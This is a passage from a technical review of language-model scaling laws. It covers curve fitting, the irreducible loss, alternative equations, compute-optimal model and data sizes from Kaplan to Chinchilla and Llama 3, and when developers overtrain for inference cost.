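Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound to find out how good a fit could be. They divided the space of possible constants into boxes and calculated the lowest penalty that any point in each box could have. They discarded boxes that could not beat the best fit so far and split the others into smaller boxes, until no remaining box could contain a meaningfully better fit. The calculation takes little compute because they rewrote the equation so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss for every run in the ladder. The highest and lowest predictions in a box are therefore at two opposite corners.

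Even a perfect search for the best-fitting curve would leave ambiguity, because very different curves can fit almost equally well. In an artificial example with ten noisy data points, two curves whose penalties were within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of 75 in compute at 300 times the largest budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be difficult, with a slope that becomes shallower partway along, and each curve followed a different part of the data. The slope can also change in real ladders, as Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their own runs. The analysis treats each measured loss as exact, so it leaves out the uncertainty from random seeds.

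### How the irreducible loss changes a forecast

Much of this disagreement comes from E, the irreducible loss. Suppose a laboratory measures a loss of 3.00 at 10^19 FLOP and 2.50 at 10^21 FLOP, and fits a power law in compute plus a floor, E. For any floor below 2.50, a curve passes exactly through both points. The table shows three such curves.

| Assumed E | Exponent | Loss at 10^20 FLOP | Loss at 10^25 FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 2.10 |
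|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 2.74 | 1.74 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 2.72 | 1.94 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 1.9 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 2.08 | 4 × 10^24 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the predictions in adjacent rows differ by about half a percent. A third run at that scale might distinguish between them if it were part of a carefully controlled ladder, but not if it came from a mixed collection of models, with errors of around 4%. Yet the choice of E changes the compute needed for a loss of 2.10 by a factor of about 50. A higher E goes with a steeper exponent, so an exponent reported without its E is incomplete.

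Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, saw the same effect in six real models from the Pythia family. Leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times as large. Li and colleagues found that taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, which leaves out E, is very common. They advise against it because taking logarithms also exaggerates errors at small values.

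### Disagreements about the equation

The equation adds a term for model size to a term for data, so doubling the data lowers the predicted loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested that assumption at Meta on two large sets of runs, Farseer (404 public runs from the team behind Step Law) and SK-Grid (134 runs of their own). They estimated the slope of the loss around each Farseer run without assuming any equation, and found that larger models gained more from extra data.

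They therefore proposed the Skaling law, which raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. When k is below 1, reducing one term lowers the loss more when the other term is smaller. For example, if k is 0.4 and extra data halves the data term from 1 to 0.5, the loss falls by 0.14 when the model term is 1 and by 0.22 when a larger model has reduced that term to 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues' equation also had an outer power, but it tied that power to the exponents inside, whereas in the Skaling law all three can vary independently.

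Videau and colleagues fitted both equations to the smaller runs and compared their average errors on runs outside the fitted range:

| Runs held back | Chinchilla equation | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| SK-Grid, more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
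| SK-Grid, both | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla, larger models | 1.16% | 1.28% |
| Chinchilla, more data | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The new law clearly improves predictions on the SK-Grid data. On the Farseer data, it helps when either model size or the amount of data increases, but hardly at all when both do, the case most like a real forecast. It makes little difference on the Chinchilla data. The fitted k was 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid but 0.77 on Chinchilla, which brings the law much closer to the original equation. Videau and colleagues think different training recipes partly explain this, since poorly chosen learning rates and batch sizes can hide or distort the interaction. If so, the right equation may depend on how well a laboratory tunes its small runs.

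The Skaling law also works when fitted with less compute. Videau and colleagues refitted it and the Chinchilla equation using only small models trained for many different lengths of time and models of many sizes trained briefly. On SK-Grid, this took about a fifth of the compute. The Skaling law's error on the largest held-out runs rose only to 1.15%, while the Chinchilla equation's rose to 14.63%.

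But the extra constant makes E even harder to estimate. Both a k below 1 and a higher floor flatten the curve at large scale, so a fit can substitute one for the other. Switching from the Chinchilla equation to the Skaling law lowered the fitted E from 1.75 to 1.14 on SK-Grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't take the near-zero value to mean that a model could predict text almost perfectly. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not distinguish a true floor from a slowly shrinking term. It is safer to treat a fitted E as part of the curve than as a measurement of how unpredictable language is.

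Other researchers allow the slope itself to change. In their survey, Li and colleagues list a broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022. With one break, it has this form:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The part above the floor a falls with exponent c₀ well below the scale d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f controls how gradual the change is. This equation can describe a bend within the ladder, but each bend adds three constants, and a bend beyond the small runs cannot be predicted from them. More constants can also make an equation harder to fit. The Step Law team's nine-constant equation had an error of 4.45% on SK-Grid's longer runs, compared with 0.58% for the six-constant Skaling law. Videau and colleagues tried other fitting methods on the nine-constant equation but could not improve it much.

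Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the two-variable formula. They fitted the recovered Chinchilla data with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which estimates a value from nearby data points. They fitted a random 80% of the runs and predicted the rest. Over 20 such splits, both methods had nearly half the squared error of the Chinchilla equation. They also fitted a separate curve in D for each model size and found that the exponent β varied between about 0.3 and 0.6, although the Chinchilla equation assumes a single value.

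This is good evidence that the equation is only approximate, but weak evidence about forecasting. Runs held out at random mostly lie among the runs used for fitting, whereas a large training run lies far outside them. In Videau and colleagues' tests, the Chinchilla equation explained 99% of the variation inside the fitted range but was still inaccurate at the edges. A neural network is even less constrained there, because its predicted loss doesn't have to keep falling. It may be better for finding the best model size at a budget that the ladder covers, which is what Barkeshli and colleagues mainly use it for. To extrapolate beyond those budgets, they still fit a power law to the results.

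### Whether theory justifies extrapolation

A good theory of why loss follows a power law might settle which equation to use and how far to trust it. One of several candidates, by Sharma and Kaplan and by Bahri and colleagues, assumes that real data varies in far fewer ways than its raw format allows, as if it lay on a surface inside a much larger space. A bigger model can divide this surface into finer patches, so its error falls as a power law whose exponent depends on the surface's number of dimensions. Barkeshli and colleagues object that text is made of separate tokens and has no obvious surface of this kind.

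Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that a model learns many separate skills, the most useful ones first. If the nth skill accounts for a share of the reducible loss proportional to 1/n^(1+s), all the skills after it together account for a share proportional to 1/n^s. That share remains once a model has learned the first n skills, so if n grows in proportion to model size, reducible loss follows a power law in model size with exponent s. This explanation depends on the skills having a power-law distribution to begin with. Liu, as described earlier, attributes the power law to interference between features.

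Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, generated sequences by wandering from point to point, and trained small Transformers to predict the next step. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. A power law fitted to the loss had about 7 times less squared error than an exponential curve as model size grew, and 24 times less as data grew. Power laws in the data may still shape the loss curves of language models, but they can't be the only possible cause of power-law loss.

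The exponents also varied with the kind of text, so an exponent measured on one kind need not hold for another. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 for text generated only from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 for text from a one-layer Transformer, and 0.50 for text from a two-layer Transformer.

A laboratory cannot yet use any of these accounts to work out E for its data or the scale at which the slope will change. They make it less surprising that power laws are so common, but they do not show that a particular power law will hold for another factor of 300. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla equation has little theoretical support and conflicts with results for some simple models. For now, the case for extrapolating depends on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

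### What a published fit should report

Readers often can't check a published scaling law. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided their measurements or the trained models. Most did not test their law in any meaningful way. Li and colleagues offer a checklist covering the equation, the training runs, the measurements and the fitting. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a paper should give:

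- The size, token count and loss of every run, including any left out of the fit and the reason. Besiroglu and colleagues would not have had to read colours off a chart.
- How the authors counted parameters and compute, in particular whether they included embeddings, and how they chose the learning rate and batch size at each size.
- The equation, the penalty and its threshold, the optimizer, its stopping rule and its starting points. Even δ varies widely. Videau and colleagues used 0.05, 50 times Hoffmann and colleagues' value, which treats most errors in a good fit as ordinary squared errors.
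- Constants with enough digits to reproduce the predictions. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β to three decimal places can still change the data term by more than 1%. Giving the size of each term at a reference scale, as in Mlodozeniec and Frei's rewritten equation, avoids most of this problem.
- The range of forecasts at the target scale, both from bootstrapped refits and from other curves that fit about as well. Standard errors for the separate constants are a poor substitute, because the constants compensate for one another.
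- A forecast for runs larger than any in the fit, with the measured result beside it.

A laboratory that plans to extrapolate by a factor of 100 in compute can run that last test over the same distance, by fitting the curve to its smallest runs and forecasting runs that used 100 times as much compute. If the forecast fails, the laboratory learns before the expensive run that it can't trust the curve over that distance. Even if it succeeds, the real forecast could still be wrong, because the slope could change at larger scales.

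## Dividing a compute budget between model size and data

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, so a team with a fixed compute budget has to halve the number of tokens if it doubles the number of parameters. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. The two best-known studies of this split gave very different results. For the compute that DeepMind spent on Gopher, one implied a model of about 480 billion parameters and the other about 67 billion.

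### Two answers

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a team would make its model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

They reached this conclusion because larger models in their runs needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. The most compute-efficient approach was therefore to train a large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would reach with unlimited training. They estimated that researchers typically trained to within about 2% of that level. By their fit, stopping at 10% rather than 2% requires a model 2.7 times as large but reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

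Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM on about 1.4. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes these ratios as close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size and amount of training text each grow with compute raised to a power of about 0.5. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter stays about the same at every scale.

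The 0.23 difference between the exponents matters more as the budget grows. At 10^21 FLOP, the two laws recommend 4.7 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. At Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, the recommendations differ by a factor of seven.

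### Finding the best size directly from the runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in two ways that don't require an equation for the loss. For the first, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times with cosine schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. Plotting the loss of every run against the compute it has used so far gives a bundle of falling curves. A small model's curve drops early and then levels off, and a larger model's curve eventually crosses below it. The lower edge of the bundle, called the envelope, is the lowest loss any run achieved with each amount of compute.

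At each of 1,500 compute levels along the envelope, they recorded the model size and token count of the best run. Power laws fitted to those points had exponents of 0.50 for both size and tokens. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling, so the method avoided the overly high losses from the middle of a cosine run.

The second method uses the isoFLOP curves described earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to the curve for each of their nine budgets and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes had an exponent of 0.49, with an 80% interval of 0.46 to 0.53.

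The isoFLOP method is easy to check by eye, but it reduces all the runs at each compute budget to one number. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated to Gopher's budget from only nine such numbers.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, partly because of how much data they had.

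Chinchilla also averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher on only four of them. It beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, on nearly all the tests used to compare them.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla used AdamW, a variant of Gopher's optimizer, Adam, and its training software kept a more precise copy of the weights. The tokenizer and the mix of text also changed slightly. AdamW outperformed Adam in tests on smaller models, so part of Chinchilla's advantage probably came from the optimizer. The pair of models trained with 10^21 FLOP better isolates the effect of size and data, though at a much smaller scale.

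The Chinchilla run is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but it doesn't establish whether 70 billion parameters was the best choice. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train a model with 40 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, for example, which would have used about the same compute.

### Deriving the split from the fitted equation

The third method starts from the equation that the previous section fitted to the small runs. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves N as the only variable:

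L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls, because the model is larger, and the third rises, because the budget pays for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are about equal, limited size and limited data add about equally to a compute-optimal model's loss. Gopher's split was far from that balance. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted imply that its limited data added 0.13 to its loss and its limited size only 0.05.

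Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best size and token count:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents depend only on α and β. When α and β are equal, model size and data both grow as the square root of compute, which is also the result of the two direct methods. The constants A and B affect only G, which sets the ratio of training tokens to parameters.

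For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, αA is 168 and βB is 763, so G is (168/763)^(1/0.7136), or 0.12. The exponent for N is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.513, and (9.6 × 10^22)^0.513 is about 6.0 × 10^11. Multiplying by G gives an N of 72 billion parameters. The table repeats the calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants.

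| Constants | Exponent for N | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.45 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 0.51 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Hoffmann and colleagues found that their third method, the fitted equation, favoured smaller models than the other two, and suggested that a slight bend in the data was the cause. The gap widens with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, their tables give 21 tokens per parameter by the envelope, 27 by isoFLOP curves and 94 by the fitted equation. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to the optimizer stopping too early. Their refitted equation agreed with the other two methods and with the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

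### A shallow optimum

The first and last rows of that table differ by a factor of more than two in model size and about five in tokens per parameter. Yet if the refit is correct, training the 32-billion-parameter model would give a loss only 0.007 above the best possible. A laboratory would need about 26% more compute to make up the difference without changing its approach.

The next table applies the refitted constants to other ways of spending Gopher's budget.

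| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Extra compute needed to match the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 294 | 1.994 | 92% |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 1.979 | 18% |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | none |
| 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 4.6 | 1.979 | 19% |
| 289 billion | 0.33 trillion | 1.1 | 1.994 | 94% |

A model half or twice the best size wastes less than a fifth of the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier equations give a different best size but a similar result. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times their best size needs at most about 20% more compute.

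Larger errors waste much more compute. In the bottom row, which is close to Gopher, a team uses nearly twice the compute it needs. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split to Hoffmann and colleagues' was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and by 4 for one on the scale of PaLM.

The shallow curve is convenient for a team choosing a model size, but it makes the minimum hard to find. At 10^19 FLOP, a typical budget for a small ladder, the refit predicts that a model 1.4 times the optimal size has a loss only about 0.009 above the minimum. That is about three times the variation between random seeds in OpenEuroLLM's ladder. Slightly worse tuning at one end of the curve can easily tilt it by that much and move the minimum. If tuning gets steadily better or worse as models grow, the minimum moves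 by different amounts at different budgets, which makes the fitted exponent wrong.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for nearly all their runs and measured losses partway through it. Those losses were too high, which made short training runs look less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Two later studies found that the small models explained the difference and that the schedule's decay contributed little.

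*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines the effect of leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues did. In the paper's formula, fitted to the Chinchilla models, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has nearly 5 million embedding parameters. When the non-embedding count grows tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5 times. When it grows from 1 billion to 10 billion, the total grows 9.6 times, so the choice of count hardly matters for large models. A team that leaves out embeddings and studies small models will therefore overestimate how fast the best model size grows with compute.

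To measure the effect, they used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial losses for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, as in Kaplan and colleagues' study. They then analysed the losses without counting embedding parameters. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.78 using the refitted constants and as C^0.74 using Hoffmann and colleagues' own, although the exponent in the original equation is near 0.5. They also trained five real models, each with fewer than 5 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

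In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the original experiment and then corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, and the best model size that each version of the experiment implies for Chinchilla's budget.

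| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning each size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The last layer of the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest.

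Another problem was that Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every run, raising the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training by then, but they needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. This made the best token count look too high at small budgets and seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warm-up with one that lasted as many tokens as the model had parameters.

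The final correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimizer's smoothing settings for each model size. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of half a million tokens, and at that size the best small models would train for only a few hundred steps. They knew about this problem and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the reported 0.73.

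Matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row of the table gives an exponent of 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that decay made little difference. In Porian and colleagues' runs, decay moved the best model size by a similar factor at each budget, so the exponent barely changed. But it lowered the loss considerably, so the earlier advice to complete every cooldown still holds for forecasting the loss of a large run.

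The two studies differ on how much the counting explains. It accounts for the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, and for 0.13 of the 0.34 gap in Porian and colleagues' experiments. Part of the reason is that Pearce and Song started from the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected result. The simulation also draws its losses from an equation fitted to well-trained models, so a bad warm-up cannot affect it. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest models were also thousands of times smaller than Porian and colleagues', which makes embeddings matter more.

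The sizes in the right-hand column vary so much because they are extrapolated from small budgets. The largest in the study was about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. None of the faults would have been obvious from the quality of the fit. Even the version that implied a model of 3 trillion parameters followed a power law almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

### How the exponents vary with data and architecture

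Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their isoFLOP analysis on two other datasets and got exponents for model size of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub. They concluded that the result didn't depend on the data. Each estimate came from only four compute budgets, and the difference is within the uncertainty of their main result. Porian and colleagues got similar values, 0.497 and 0.518, on two web collections.

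DeepSeek LLM compared three collections of text. Pearce and Song report that the exponents differed slightly between them and that cleaner text favoured larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the same result as a lower optimal number of tokens per parameter for better data. This is plausible, because if the model learns more from each token, the data term in the equation shrinks and adding parameters becomes the better use of extra compute. A laboratory that improves its data filtering after finishing its ladder may therefore be using an outdated split between model size and data.

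The best split between model size and data also depends on the network's design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design whose computation grows linearly with text length. The best xLSTM models used fewer tokens per parameter than the best Transformers. The study's exponents for growth with compute were 0.575 for model size and 0.424 for tokens, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute.

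Small differences like these matter more the further a laboratory extrapolates. If it extends its curve by a factor of 10,000 in compute, an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model 32% larger and cuts the tokens per parameter by more than 40%. That mistake would waste only a few percent of the budget, because loss changes little near the optimum. An error of 0.1 in the exponent would make the model 2.5 times too large, and an error of 0.23 more than eight times too large.

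### How Meta chose the size of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides the clearest published example of a laboratory using this procedure for a very large run. Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 65 times Chinchilla's. It first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The team found the lowest point of each isoFLOP curve and fitted a power law to the number of training tokens at those points. Extrapolating the law to the full budget, 3,800 times the largest in the experiments, gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

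That forecast works out at 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's figure. The ratio was only about 23 in the largest experiments behind the forecast, but it rose with scale because the exponent for tokens was slightly above a half.

Meta's published constants don't reproduce its forecast. With an exponent of 0.53 and a multiplier of 0.29, the law gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for a model of about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 gives the published forecast, so Meta probably truncated the exponent. As with the Chinchilla constants, two decimal places are too few to extrapolate this far.

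The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla data would have given a different answer from Meta's, about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Meta could not have known from its smaller training runs which answer was closer to the truth, but even by these constants its choice wasted only about 7% of its compute.

Meta noticed that its isoFLOP curves became flatter as the compute budget grew, and inferred that its large model's performance would be fairly robust to small changes in the split between model size and data. This is right for loss, and the Chinchilla equation predicts the same flattening, because the penalty for a poor split shrinks along with the reducible loss. But a model twice the optimal size still wastes the same fraction of the budget at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^19, and that fraction costs far more money at the larger scale.

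### Twenty tokens per parameter

Many practitioners reduce these results to the rule that a model should be trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The number comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' envelope method, which gave between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at exactly 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the figure an empirical calibration, not a clean consequence of the fitted coefficients.

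If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. Raising a number to the power 1/0.35 nearly cubes it, so a 10% error in B/A changes the ratio by about 30%. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for B alone was about 60% of its value. Errors in the other constants offset much of the error in B within the range of the data, but the constants are still a poor basis for a precise ratio.

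The evidence establishes that GPT-3 and Gopher, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, were much too large for their compute budgets. It also supports using tens of tokens per parameter for ordinary Transformers trained on text that is mostly not repeated. The best ratio is less certain at the largest scales, where no one has published an isoFLOP curve. For Llama 3's budget, Chinchilla's refitted constants give about 17 tokens per parameter, while Meta's extrapolation from smaller training runs gave 41.

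The number of tokens per parameter also depends on what counts as a token. On a sample of English, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94, so twenty tokens per parameter means about 63 characters of text per parameter with Llama 2's tokenizer and 79 with Llama 3's. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained all their models on less than one full pass through their data, so their results don't cover training on repeated text.

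The rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so many developers train smaller models for longer. For a team that wants the compute-optimal split, 20 tokens per parameter is a sensible centre for the range of model sizes in its first isoFLOP curves. If the team skips these experiments and adopts the rule, but the true optimum for its data is 5 or 80, it would waste a little under a fifth of its compute by the refitted constants.

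## When to depart from the compute-optimal size

The compute-optimal split leaves out the cost of running a model after training. It also assumes unlimited new text, a network that uses every parameter on every token, and arithmetic at a fixed precision. The best model size changes when any of these assumptions fails. For example, a smaller model is better if it will be used heavily, and a larger one is better if text is scarce.

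### The cost of use

A model in use needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because it makes predictions but skips the backward pass. Suppose a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then processes S tokens for its users, including both their prompts and its replies. Its lifetime compute is:

6ND + 2NS

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size and token count that reach a chosen loss with the lowest total. For the Chinchilla equation, the total is lowest when:

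αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β

If S is zero, this is the condition for the compute-optimal split. As S grows, the loss from limited size should increase relative to the loss from limited data, which means training a smaller model on more text. The condition has no general solution for N, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically.

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the best model for Gopher's training budget has 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens. A model with 40 billion parameters reaches the same loss after 2.8 trillion tokens, using 17% more training compute. It then uses 64 billion fewer FLOP for every token it processes, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would process that many in five months.

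The table applies the same constants to heavier use. Every model in it has the same predicted loss.

| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.0× | none |
| 5 trillion | 40 billion | 2.8 trillion | 70 | 1.2× | 18% |
| 17 trillion | 30 billion | 4.8 trillion | 161 | 1.5× | 38% |
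| 130 trillion | 20 billion | 15.4 trillion | 770 | 3.2× | 64% |

These savings require steeply more training compute as the model shrinks. By this equation, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach the target loss, however much text it trained on.

FLOP counts also understate the cost of serving. A model generates its reply one token at a time, which can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training but 1% when generating text. If a laboratory wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters and serve 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal size needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the best choice but costs 36% more. Serving many users at once makes better use of the chips and would shrink that gap.

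The lower rows of the table are less certain, because Hoffmann and colleagues rarely trained beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested much longer training on 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. When they fitted the Chinchilla equation only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more text would reduce the loss. That fit gave an irreducible loss of 0.17, compared with 1.45 for all the runs. A team planning for heavy use therefore needs some very long runs in its ladder, or it will choose a model that is too small.

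The calculation also requires a forecast of demand before training starts, and it assumes that demand depends only on the model's loss. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) adds revenue to the calculation. It models a company with no competitors that can charge more for a better model, sells more tokens if it lowers the price, and pays for both training and serving. In this model, as hardware and methods improve, the company's training compute should grow at most about 4.1-fold a year if the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, and at most 7.6-fold if it rises in proportion to quality. Actual growth has been about fivefold a year.

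A company can't use Hao and Merrill's theory to decide whether to overtrain. The theory sets quality equal to the smaller of aN^α and bD^β, so extra text doesn't improve quality unless the model grows too. They defend this simplification on the grounds that size and data mostly need to grow together in the Chinchilla equation. But the 40-billion-parameter model above can replace the larger one only because extra text partly makes up for its smaller size.

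### How far developers overtrain

Most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, train well past 20 tokens per parameter. The table's figures come from Sardana and colleagues for the three small Llama models, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* for Qwen2 and Nemotron-4, and Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) for DBRX and Phi-3. The other two rows use the developers' own figures. DBRX and Kimi K2 use only some of their parameters on each token, and the last column counts only the parameters used.

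| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Phi-3 medium | 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 343 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
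| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DBRX | 2024 | 36 of 132 billion | 12 trillion | 333 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is highest for small models, which people choose because they cost less to run. Meta trained its 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models on similar amounts of text, so their ratios differ by a factor of almost 50. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

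By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, Llama 3 8B should have the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters, but it took 5.5 times as much compute to train as the larger model would. Because the smaller model uses less compute per token, it makes up the difference after processing about 11 trillion tokens in use. The true figure is probably higher, since equations fitted to shorter runs overstate the benefit of training on so much text.

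### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

Developers usually fine-tune a base model before release, training it further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning for instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

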